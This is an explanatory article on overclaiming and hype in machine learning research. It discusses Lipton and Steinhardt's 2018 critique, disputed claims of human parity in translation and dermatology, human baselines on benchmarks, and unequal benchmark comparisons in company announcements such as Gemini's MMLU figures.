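# Overclaiming and hype in reporting machine learning results

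## What overclaiming is, and the 2018 critique by Lipton and Steinhardt

Overclaiming means stating a research result more strongly or more broadly than the evidence supports. In machine learning, which builds systems by fitting them to data, the overclaim is often only a few words, such as saying that a system is "human-level", "understands" text, or has "solved" a task. The measurements behind such claims may still be sound. Underclaiming is the opposite mistake of stating that systems are less capable than the evidence shows.

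Overclaiming can be corrected by rewriting the text of a paper without changing its numbers. This distinguishes it from fraud, in which someone invents or alters results, and from honest error, in which the results are unintentionally wrong. Data leakage is a well-studied honest error in which information about the test gets into the material a system learns from, so the system scores better than it would on anything new. Fixing the leak changes the reported score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields.

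Overclaiming comes in degrees because it is a matter of wording. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *RIGOURATE* that overstated claims are rarely outright false. To demonstrate their tool for scoring overstatement, they worded one finding at four strengths without changing the evidence. The finding was about embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents sentences. Their model rated each version from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). A cautious version, in which observations "suggest" that the embeddings' movement toward the origin is "one of several dynamics", got 0.1. A version that described the movement as "consistent" and added a benefit nobody had measured got 0.6. A version with the words "We formally prove" got 0.85, since the evidence consisted of measurements and plots. The automatic scores behind the tool agreed only partly with those of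 two human raters (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the order of the four versions is more meaningful than their exact scores.

Overclaiming also appears in wider lists of doubtful research practices. Leech and colleagues catalogued such practices in *Questionable practices in machine learning* (2024). The headings in Christopher Beckham's blog post *paper thoughts* follow that catalogue and include "Over/underclaiming".

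### Basic terms

Suppose a team builds a system that names the species of bird in a photograph. The team tests it on a fixed set of 1,000 photographs and counts the right answers. The photographs and the scoring rule together are a benchmark, and a public ranking of the systems tested on it is a leaderboard. The new system gets 91% right. The team compares it with an older system, the baseline, which gets 88%. Three biology students averaged 90% on the same test, and their average is the human baseline. The team had made two changes, adding a new component and training for longer, so it removes the component and runs the test again, an experiment called an ablation. If the score drops only to 90.8%, nearly all the improvement came from longer training.

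The team can truthfully report the highest score so far on this benchmark, which is usually what "state of the art" means. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that this claim often appears in more than 30% of abstracts at major venues. The team would overclaim if it credited the new component with the gain, or if it wrote that the system identifies birds better than people do. The second claim goes too far because the evidence covers three students and a set of photographs, not people in general or actual birds. Claims of "human parity", such as the one researchers announced for machine translation in 2018, also rest on a human baseline.

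### Four patterns

In July 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt, machine learning researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, presented a critique of their own field, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), at a debates workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It described four patterns: speculation presented as explanation, failure to identify the source of gains, mathematics used to impress rather than clarify, and misuse of language. They took examples from their own papers and those of established researchers, to spare students who could not easily respond. They said the critique was not a full or balanced assessment of the field, and they acknowledged that reproducibility had improved considerably over the previous decade.

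Their main example of speculation is batch normalization, a very widely used and effective technique that rescales the signals passing between the layers of a neural network during training. In 2015, its inventors argued that training is hard because the distribution of signals inside the network keeps changing, which they called "internal covariate shift", and that the technique works by reducing this change. But they never specified how to measure the change, so nobody could check whether it had shrunk. Later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong, but by then other authors were repeating it as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt don't object to speculation that is clearly marked. They praise the paper on dropout, another training technique, for putting its long comparison with sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding.

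In the second pattern, which the bird team's ablation guards against, authors propose several changes at once and report a better score but never test the changes separately. This happens often, and readers then assume that every change matters. The authors also appear to have done more work than a team with a single idea, even though they skipped the separate tests. Lipton and Steinhardt cite an experiment on language models by Melis and colleagues, which showed that a series of papers had reported real improvements but wrongly credited them to new network designs. Melis and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training starts, equally carefully for old and new designs. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design from 1997 that had hardly changed since, then scored best.

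Lipton and Steinhardt use the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him that a paper needed more equations, and meant this simply as a description of how reviewers behave. Their example is again a technique that works. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for adjusting a network's weights, included a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, those whose error surface is a single bowl. But the paper was mainly about non-convex problems, such as training neural networks, so the theorem did little to support its main claim. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam's success in practice did not depend on the theorem, which supports the suspicion that it was included to impress.

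### Misuse of language

The fourth pattern is the plainest form of overclaiming, and Lipton and Steinhardt divide it into three kinds. The first is the suggestive definition, in which a researcher gives a technical object a name whose everyday meaning implies a claim that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "reading comprehension", "curiosity", "thought vectors" and a "consciousness prior". Once such a name has a technical sense, later authors must either keep using it or confuse readers by replacing it.

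The name of a task can overstate what a system does, as "reading comprehension" shows. In one well-known dataset, a system reads a news article and answers a question about it. Researchers who examined the questions found that 73% could be answered from a single sentence of the article and 2% required several sentences, while the remaining 25% were ambiguous or contained errors. Simple models beat the elaborate ones that others had built for the task. A high score on that dataset measures how well a system matches questions to sentences, which is not what newspaper readers will imagine when they hear that a machine comprehends what it reads.

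The complaint is older than modern machine learning. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what remains to be shown, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something. He ended by supposing that other fields had faults just as bad. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since brought the passage new attention by listing "the lure of wishful mnemonics" among the fallacies of AI, as the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts. Lipton and Steinhardt quote another warning from the 1976 paper, that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will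 save us the trouble".

Overloaded terms, the next kind, are terms with an exact meaning that authors stretch. "Deconvolution" is the reversal of a mathematical operation called convolution. Deep learning papers came to use it for a different operation, so readers now have to work out which one an author means. In statistics, "covariate shift" meant specifically that the inputs to a model change while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. The batch normalization paper used the phrase more loosely, and became so popular that in 2018 it was the first result in a Google Scholar search for the term. Papers on fairness took "disparate impact" from legal doctrine and applied it to a simple equation about a model's outputs. Lipton and Steinhardt worry that policymakers who read such papers will think fairness is easier to build in than it is. Using an unsolved problem's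 name for an easier task can also make the problem look solved.

The last kind is the "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs several meanings together, such as "consciousness" or "thinking". The example that matters most for overclaiming is "generalization". In the technical sense, a model generalizes if it does well on new examples drawn from the same source as its training data. People also use the word for transfer to a different population, and for results that carry over from the laboratory to the real world. Evidence for generalization in the technical sense is plentiful and easy to get, but an author who writes only that a model "generalizes well" invites readers to assume that it also generalizes in the other two senses.

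### "Dermatologist-level" and "human-level"

Lipton and Steinhardt pay particular attention to comparisons with people. Their main example is *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), in which Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues trained an image classifier on about 129,000 pictures covering 2,032 skin diseases. They tested it against at least 21 board-certified dermatologists on pictures whose diagnosis a biopsy had confirmed. The three tests used 135, 130 and 111 images, and each mixed one kind of cancer with one kind of harmless growth that resembles it, such as melanomas with ordinary moles. For each image, the doctors chose either to biopsy or treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient.

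Researchers measure performance on such a test by sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader flags, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions that a reader leaves alone. The classifier gives each image a probability of cancer, so the researchers could move the cut-off to raise one measure while lowering the other, and draw a curve of the combinations it could reach. Each dermatologist made one decision per image and so appears as a single point. Most of the points fell below the curve, so for each of those dermatologists there was a cut-off at which the classifier would have done better.

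Lipton and Steinhardt object that the classifier and the dermatologists perform fundamentally different tasks. A practising dermatologist meets all sorts of circumstances and has to cope when they change unpredictably, whereas the classifier had shown low error only on test images of the kind it was trained for. The design of the test bears them out. In a clinic nobody narrows the possibilities to two beforehand, and nobody removes the blurry cases, as the researchers did. When Esteva and colleagues tried a broader task, sorting lesions into nine groups of diseases, the classifier scored 55.4% and two dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0%. That too is dermatologist-level, and far less impressive to a patient. (Esteva and colleagues called this comparison inconclusive, because many of its labels came from dermatologists and not from biopsies.)

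Esteva and colleagues acknowledged most of this in the body of their paper. They wrote that they restricted the comparison to images, that a dermatologist's impression also draws on context, and that the method still needed testing in a real clinic. But the title includes "dermatologist-level", and the abstract raises the prospect of low-cost "universal access to vital diagnostic care" through billions of smartphones. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that machine learning papers usually support such claims of social benefit with performance figures alone, and that no mechanism holds researchers to account when the benefit fails to appear.

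The narrow 2017 claim about images has held up well. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) pooled 19 studies, from literature up to August 2022, in which algorithms and clinicians judged images taken through a dermatoscope, a skin microscope. The algorithms reached 86.3% sensitivity and 78.4% specificity, against 84.2% and 74.4% for expert dermatologists. Salinas and colleagues call this performance clinically comparable, and they ask for future studies in real-world settings. The 2017 result could not support the suggestion that the machine did a dermatologist's job, and five years of further studies had mostly tested the same narrow task of judging images.

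Lipton and Steinhardt contrast this paper with a more careful one. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported the first system to beat the published human score on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. A system gets five guesses per image and errs if none is the right label. Theirs erred on 4.94% of images, against 5.1% for the human baseline. They explained that the baseline came from one annotator, who had practised on other ImageNet pictures and worked through 1,500 test images with sample photographs of each category on the screen. They also pointed out that the benchmark favours machines, since it includes 120 breeds of dog that few people can tell apart, and that their system still failed on images that people find easy. They wrote that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general.

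Even this comparison is weaker than the subtitle, *Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*, suggests. The human error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images has a standard error of nearly 0.6 percentage points, several times the gap between the two scores, and another annotator might have done better or worse. The claim is still well qualified compared with those in similar papers, but the qualifications were lost in popular coverage. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a popular article that credits image classifiers with "surpassing human abilities", at a time when other researchers had shown that such networks relied on accidental cues, in one case labelling pictures of Asian people in red clothes as ping-pong balls. They conclude that one careful paper among many less careful ones was not enough to correct the public discussion.

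### Causes, remedies and objections

Lipton and Steinhardt label their account of the causes as speculation, as they advise others to do. They suspect that strong results breed complacency, so that authors feel free to attach any story to them and reviewers feel unable to reject the paper. The field had also grown very fast since about 2012, so each experienced reviewer had more papers to read, and inexperienced reviewers may be easier to impress with a theorem or a new architecture. They also point to money and publicity. Journalists like machines that resemble people, and Lipton had met investors who were drawn to startups whose research had been in the news.

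Lipton and Steinhardt suggest modest remedies. Authors should ask what worked and why, as well as how well, and should run ablations, study their system's errors and check that a result survives a change of settings or dataset. Before including an explanation, they should ask whether they would rely on it to get a system to work. Reviewers should ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" They should rate a paper with one simple idea that helps and two negative results above a paper that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing them separately, though in practice the first paper can look weaker. Lipton and Steinhardt also want retrospective surveys that remove inflated claims and replace human-sounding names with sober ones, and they want conferences to make room for critical writing. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences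 Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) makes a similar request of conferences seven years later, arguing that they accept and sometimes honour flawed papers, which encourages others to produce hyped work.

Several readers of early drafts replied that a noisy research process may be faster. They compared it to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, which takes many rough steps based on small samples of data and is usually faster than a method that computes each step exactly. The best case for this view is the 2012 ImageNet paper that set off the deep learning boom. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the results were so important, and the experiments needed so much computation, that waiting for ablations was perhaps not worthwhile. They also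 report concerns that high standards might keep out odd and original ideas, or slow publication to the pace of economics, where a single paper can take years. Another argument they report is that it may be useful for some people to build systems and others to tidy up afterwards.

Lipton and Steinhardt answer that meeting their standards usually takes a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that an idea that cannot meet them should be published anyway. To the objection that nobody can argue with success, they reply that much of the loose culture came after the success, and that many of the papers behind deep learning were careful empirical studies. Their estimate of a few days is the weak point, since ablating a very large model can mean paying for the whole training run again. But that expense applies only to experiments, and adding "on these photographs" to a title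 takes no computing time, so the case for speed does little to excuse the misuse of language.

### Whether it is a trend

Lipton and Steinhardt used the word "trends" in their 2018 title, but they gave examples without counts and wrote that they were speculating when they called the patterns more common than before. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) have since measured the change in vocabulary, in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*. They searched abstracts from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for sensational words, using an existing list with categories such as novelty, importance and scale. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or from about two to between three and four in a 200-word abstract. Novelty words roughly doubled and scale words tripled. The rate rose more slowly in papers outside machine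 learning on arXiv, the preprint server, so a general change in scientific writing does not fully explain the increase.

A word count cannot show that any of these claims lacked support. It includes "novel" whether or not the method is new, and researchers will have more reason to use such words if their field achieves more. The list also misses the term "dermatologist-level" and theorems that prove nothing relevant.

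Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to measure how boldly papers are written, separately from what they achieve. They extracted the methods and results from 8,485 papers submitted to another large conference, ICLR, between 2017 and 2025. For each paper, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from that content, in styles from timid to promotional, and a second model judged whether the original made stronger claims than each new one. Human judges agreed with the model in 88% of a sample of comparisons. By this measure, boldness at ICLR fell slightly in the years after the critique, from 2018 to 2022, and rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the later rise to AI writing assistants, which the 2018 critique could not have listed as a cause. Among papers from 2024 and 2025, they estimate that 20.9% of the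 text was AI-written in the boldest tenth of abstracts, compared with 9.0% in the mildest tenth. The link is a correlation, but it fits their observation that language models had difficulty writing timid abstracts.

In the same data, bolder abstracts did not get better review scores. But among papers with equal scores from the same field and year, one extra point of boldness, on a scale from about −5 to 5, was associated with about 24 more citations and more mentions in the media. If bold wording is rewarded, the reward seems to come from readers after publication rather than from reviewers.

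## "Human-level" claims: machine translation and language understanding

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (March 2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had reached human parity at translating Chinese news into English. They defined what they meant by parity, described their test in detail and released the data, which allowed other researchers to find out within months what was wrong with the claim.

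Hassan and colleagues first defined parity informally, saying that a machine reaches it if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human one. In their experiment, they used a statistical definition, under which people score machine and human translations of the same test set, and the machine has reached parity if the two sets of scores show no statistically significant difference.

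The test set consisted of 2,001 sentences from news articles and came from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition. Microsoft paid a translation company to translate the sentences without translation software. Bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, then saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article. They rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. The researchers mixed in damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice them. After at least 1,827 ratings for each set of translations, the best system averaged 69.0 and the new human translations 68.5, which was not a significant difference.

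The result depended heavily on which human translations the researchers used. The machine clearly beat WMT's own published human translation of the same sentences, which averaged only 62.1. Hassan and colleagues knew that this translation contained errors, and they based their claim of "human parity" on the harder comparison. But the human translations in that comparison all came from one company.

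"Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation" (Hassan et al., 2018) says that parity did not mean error-free translation, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text. In a simpler public announcement, Microsoft (2018) said the team believed it had built the first system to translate sentences of Chinese news "with the same quality and accuracy as a person".

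### Why finding no difference does not establish equality

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two things were equal. If the data would not be surprising, the two may be equal, or the ratings may be too few or too inconsistent to reveal a difference. Under the statistical definition, a team that collected only a handful of ratings could declare parity for almost any system.

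Microsoft's test also included Google Translate output that human editors had corrected. The researchers ran the same evaluation three times on the same sentences. Microsoft's systems scored significantly higher than the edited version in the first round, but there was no significant difference in the second. When the researchers pooled all three rounds, the difference was significant again. By their definition, the systems were at parity with the edited version in the second round but not in the pooled data, although none of the translations had changed.

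To support a claim of equality, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is very probably smaller. Hassan and colleagues might well have passed such a test, because they had so many ratings and the averages were only half a point apart. But extra ratings help only if the raters can perceive the differences. The more serious doubt about the 2018 claim was whether crowd workers who scored single sentences could detect the machine's mistakes.

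### Whole articles instead of single sentences

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave the same human and machine translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. The raters saw both translations of a text side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. The material was 55 whole articles and two sets of 120 single sentences, including a few items with scrambled words to catch careless raters. Four raters also saw the Chinese original and judged adequacy, or how well a translation expresses its meaning. Four others saw only the translations and judged fluency, or how good the English is.

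The table gives the share of untied ratings in which raters preferred the human translation. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if raters had no preference.

| | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 86 of 189, or 46% (p = .244) | 104 of 178, or 58% (p < .05) |
| Fluency | 106 of 172, or 62% (p < .01) | 99 of 143, or 69% (p < .001) |

The professionals had no significant preference when judging the adequacy of single sentences, as in Microsoft's test. This is again weak evidence of equality, because by a rough calculation, 86 wins out of 189 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 53%. When the professionals judged the adequacy of whole articles, they preferred the human translation. They preferred it for fluency even in single sentences. Microsoft had asked its crowd workers only about meaning, so bad English would have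 lowered the machine's score only if it obscured the meaning. The fluency result surprised Läubli and colleagues, because researchers had regarded fluent output as the main strength of this kind of system.

In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator rendered the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent. A rater who sees only one of these sentences, without the rest of the article, cannot notice that the name changes, so a test on separate sentences could not penalize the inconsistency.

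Läubli and colleagues noted that their experiment was not a direct replication, since they had changed the raters, the rating method and the length of the texts. They wrote that their different result did not imply an error by either team. Their raters agreed only weakly, with scores between 0.13 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study is good evidence that the evaluation method affects the verdict, but weaker evidence of how far ahead the human translators were.

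### Translated test text and expert raters

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues found a problem with the test set. Half of the Chinese sentences came from English articles that WMT had translated into Chinese, because it was common to use one test set in both directions. For those sentences, Microsoft's system was turning a translation back into its original language. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and so easier for a machine to translate. The originally Chinese half of this test set had a 13% more varied vocabulary, measured as the number of different words in samples of the same length.

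Toral and colleagues asked five people to rank translations by a human, Microsoft's system and Google Translate, and showed them the neighbouring Chinese sentences. The human translation ranked significantly higher on text originally written in Chinese. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's system ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

They then reanalysed the ratings that Microsoft had released and found a similar pattern. On originally Chinese sentences, the crowd workers had scored the human translations about 5 points out of 100 higher than the machine's. The difference just missed significance across all sentences (p = .06), but reached it when Toral and colleagues analysed the originally Chinese ones alone. It disappeared on originally English sentences, so including them in the test set had hidden a difference that Microsoft's own crowd workers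 had noticed. This is probably the most damaging finding for the parity claim, because it needed no new raters or methods.

The results also differed with the raters' expertise. Two of the five raters were professional translators, and the other three were bilingual researchers in language technology. Toral and colleagues turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that rates competitors by whom they beat. On originally Chinese text, the human translation led Microsoft's system by 1.05 points among the professionals and by 0.38 among the researchers, whose preference was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more. With so few raters, this result is no more than suggestive, but it fits earlier findings that crowd workers are more lenient towards machine translation than professionals are.

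The two groups of critics later combined and extended their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They concluded that the parity finding came from weaknesses in the evaluation, which had followed the field's accepted best practice. They also found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine translations. They recommended that researchers use professional translators as raters, show them whole documents, ask about fluency as well as adequacy, and test only on text originally in the source language.

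Another result from 2018 was worded better. At that year's WMT, an English-to-Czech system scored significantly higher than the human translation in a similar evaluation. This was a stronger result than Microsoft's, yet the organisers warned readers not to take it as evidence of parity.

### Human baselines in tests of language understanding

Microsoft's critics could collect new judgements because they had the human translations. In tests of natural language understanding (NLU), the human baseline is often just one number on a leaderboard, and readers rarely learn how it was obtained. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined several of these baselines in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* Their main example was SuperGLUE, a benchmark of ten tasks such as answering questions about a passage. By then the best systems beat the human baseline on six of the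 ten tasks, and the baseline ranked eighth on the overall leaderboard.

On almost all the tasks, people answered far fewer questions than the systems. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the test set. They got 89% right, against 92.4% for the best system. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, almost as large as the 3.4-point gap.

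The pay and motivation of the crowd workers who set the human baselines also varied. Workers on ReCoRD, a reading task, earned $3.60 an hour on average, while those on BoolQ earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may partly explain why systems did so much better than people on ReCoRD (96.4 against 91.7). On another reading task, people answered 18.2% of two-choice questions incorrectly, and nobody had reported their pay.

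Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. In another item, "Mass of the object" counts as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A careful reader loses points on such items, while a system may gain them because it trains on thousands of examples from the same source and can learn patterns in how the annotators answered, including their mistakes.

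These flaws affect the human score differently. Testing people on a small random sample makes their score less precise, but is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Poor pay and wrong official answers probably lower the score, though nobody had measured by how much, and so make claims of superhuman performance look stronger than they are. Declerck and colleagues therefore concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They also acknowledged that nobody had shown under fair conditions that people were still better, so citing their paper in 2023 as proof that the systems were below human level would also have been overclaiming.

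They recommend that benchmark makers report how many people they tested, who those people were, what they were paid and what instructions they received, and publish the individual answers. Readers would need the same details to judge later claims, such as Google's in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra had outperformed human experts.

### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

The systems in the 2018 dispute are long out of date, and large language models have since overtaken systems built only for translation. The WMT competition has also moved in the direction the critics wanted. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems on whole, multi-paragraph documents chosen to be difficult, and used professional annotators. In the summary *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, co-author Dranch (2025) reports that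 Google's Gemini 2.5 won the most human evaluations and that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below the large language models on every task.

Those wins rank the systems against each other, so they do not show how the systems compare with human translators. The organisers of a separate task on specialist terms at WMT (2025) described general translation as being of "nearly human quality", at least between languages with plenty of data, but the translation of scientific, financial and legal texts as far from solved. Comparisons with people may become harder, because the organisers of WMT (2026) planned to supply reference translations for only some of the languages, and these would be machine output that people had corrected or software had selected. Nobody would have translated the text from scratch, so such references cannot serve as a human baseline.

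A benchmark released in September 2026 seems at first to show that machine translation is far below human level. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages for the Last Translation Benchmark. For each example, a contributor wrote a source text, a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. One source text is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, and leading models used it even though the sentence implies that both nurses are men. A language model checks each translation against the rules. The best of the 29 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed between 37% and 44% of a difficult subset of 911 examples, depending on which model did the checking. The human translations passed at least 90%.

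Neither figure measures ordinary translation quality, because of how the examples were selected. While a contributor works, up to ten models translate the text, and Zouhar and colleagues accept it only if all but two of the ten fail. A system that mistranslates one sentence in a thousand would score 0% on a benchmark made up of just those sentences. The human translation has to pass before the example can enter, so its high score is guaranteed. Zouhar and colleagues state that the benchmark is not meant to estimate the quality a typical user would see. They also report that contributors made ten attempts on average before they had a valid example, so the failures took some effort to find. Citing the benchmark as evidence that AI gets most translations wrong would be underclaiming.

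The benchmark is more informative about what the models get wrong and whether people notice. When Zouhar and colleagues showed several models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. So the models could usually produce a good translation when told where the difficulty was.

In a separate check, 22 bilingual annotators rated translations of 317 of the examples. Before they saw the rules, they gave the human translations an average of 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0. After they saw the rules, the averages were 90.8 and 68.1. The annotators may have overlooked real errors at first, much as a reader of single sentences would have overlooked the app's changing name in 2018. Or reading the rules may have led them to adopt the contributor's view of what matters. Either way, the initial gap of about four points is small for texts that contributors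 had picked because machines fail on them.

### Easy questions and consistency

Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the public still distrusts machine translation because one serious error is enough to destroy a user's confidence. An average score can hide such errors in any field. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues could still list mathematics as an area where systems were far behind people, because systems scored 54.2% on a set of word problems and people scored 87%. But by November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues could begin *Humanity’s First Exam* with a gold-medal performance in the world finals of a programming contest and a computer-checked result on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. They ask why the same models still fail at tasks that people find simple.

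Kelly and colleagues' benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then counted a group as passed only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is expected from chance alone, since a model that errs at random 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Most of the remaining errors (73%) were in visual perception.

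The 96% to 98% figure is the relevant one for someone who asks a single question and can check the answer, while the 86% is closer to what matters for a company that wants to automate a task and leave it running. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to a person. This filter is much milder than the Last Translation Benchmark's, but it still makes the models look less reliable than they would on easy questions in general.

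The 86% figure by itself also doesn't show that the models are below human level. Kelly and colleagues say that most people can answer the questions, which is a weaker standard than getting every variant right every time. People also miscount mugs when they are tired or in a hurry, so a fair human baseline would require people to answer the same variants repeatedly under the same all-or-nothing rule.

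## "State of the art" claims and unequal comparisons

When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, it compared the largest, Gemini Ultra, with human experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). This benchmark has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. On its product page, Google put Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0% beside 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4, which it labelled "Previous SOTA".

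The two models had answered under different conditions. GPT-4's score came from 5-shot prompting, in which the model sees five sample questions with their answers and then answers the new question directly. Gemini's score came from a method Google calls CoT@32, short for "chain of thought" with 32 samples. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer 32 times, and the most common answer counts if enough of the 32 agree. Otherwise, the model uses the answer it would have given without written reasoning. Google used a separate set of questions to decide how much agreement was enough.

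Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives both models' scores under both methods. Google had measured GPT-4's CoT@32 score itself in November, before the launch.

| | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 90.0% (CoT@32) | 86.4% (5-shot) | +3.6 |
| Both 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Both CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |

Gemini's 3.6-point lead came from comparing its CoT@32 score with GPT-4's 5-shot score. With CoT@32 for both models, Gemini still leads, so the mixed comparison exaggerated its lead by less than a point. With 5-shot prompting for both, however, Gemini trails by 2.7 points. Failing to report that the ranking depends on the method was the more serious problem. Google could fairly have reported the best Gemini can do with plenty of computation by also printing GPT-4's CoT@32 score of 87.3%.

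The comparison with people was weaker. Gemini led the experts by 0.24 points, about the same as the standard error of a 90% score on 16,000 questions. The benchmark's makers had estimated the experts' score, which was also open to the usual doubts about human baselines. With 5-shot prompting, Gemini scored six points below the experts. Even with 32 chains of thought, it reached only 85.0% without the fallback rule.

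Google disclosed the difference in a footnote on the product page, which said that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques". In the launch post, *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) credited a "new benchmark approach" with significant improvements but did not mention that GPT-4's figure came from a different approach. Only readers of the technical report would learn that the difference could reverse the ranking.

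Google applied a stricter standard to itself on another benchmark, HellaSwag, which tests common sense by multiple choice. It found that a little extra training on web pages matching the benchmark's training set raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, above the 92.3% it measured for GPT-4 under the same prompting. Google left that result out of its main comparison and instead reported Gemini Ultra's score without the extra training, 87.8% against GPT-4's 95.3%.

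### Comparisons by other companies

Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) describes comparisons by OpenAI and Anthropic that are similar to Google's. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it compared the model's MMLU score of 88.7%, obtained with chain of thought, to scores that other models got without it. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when tested the same way as the others, which cut its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned chain of thought for GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models hadn't used it.

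Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 using scores from OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both models. Chan considers Anthropic's choice reasonable because outsiders find it hard to keep track of a rival's updates. After using the models, Chan thought Claude 3 was slightly better than any version of GPT-4 available when Claude 3 launched. One user's impression is limited evidence, but Anthropic's conclusion could be right even if its comparison was poor.

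Chan advises checking which models, benchmarks and methods a company chose, and ignoring differences of less than one percentage point when all the scores are high. Researchers can also bias a comparison by tuning only their own system. The older LSTM, for example, beat newer designs once it was tuned as carefully as they were.

### What a higher average establishes

Even when the comparison is equal, a system may have the highest average score because of a few tasks, and authors usually check only the average. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on state-of-the-art claims, YongKyung Oh of the University of California, Los Angeles, says that readers who see "state of the art" expect the improvement to be large enough to matter, to appear on most tasks, and to remain after small changes to the benchmark.

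Oh searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six conferences for the term "state of the art". In 2025, the share that contained it ranged from 20% at ACL, a language processing conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and exceeded 30% at only two of the six. These shares don't measure how many papers claim state-of-the-art results, because the search counts papers that merely mention "state-of-the-art methods" and misses those that claim "the best performance". Between 2021 and 2025, the share fell by about 12 percentage points at CVPR and 13 at ACL, and changed by less than five points at the other four.

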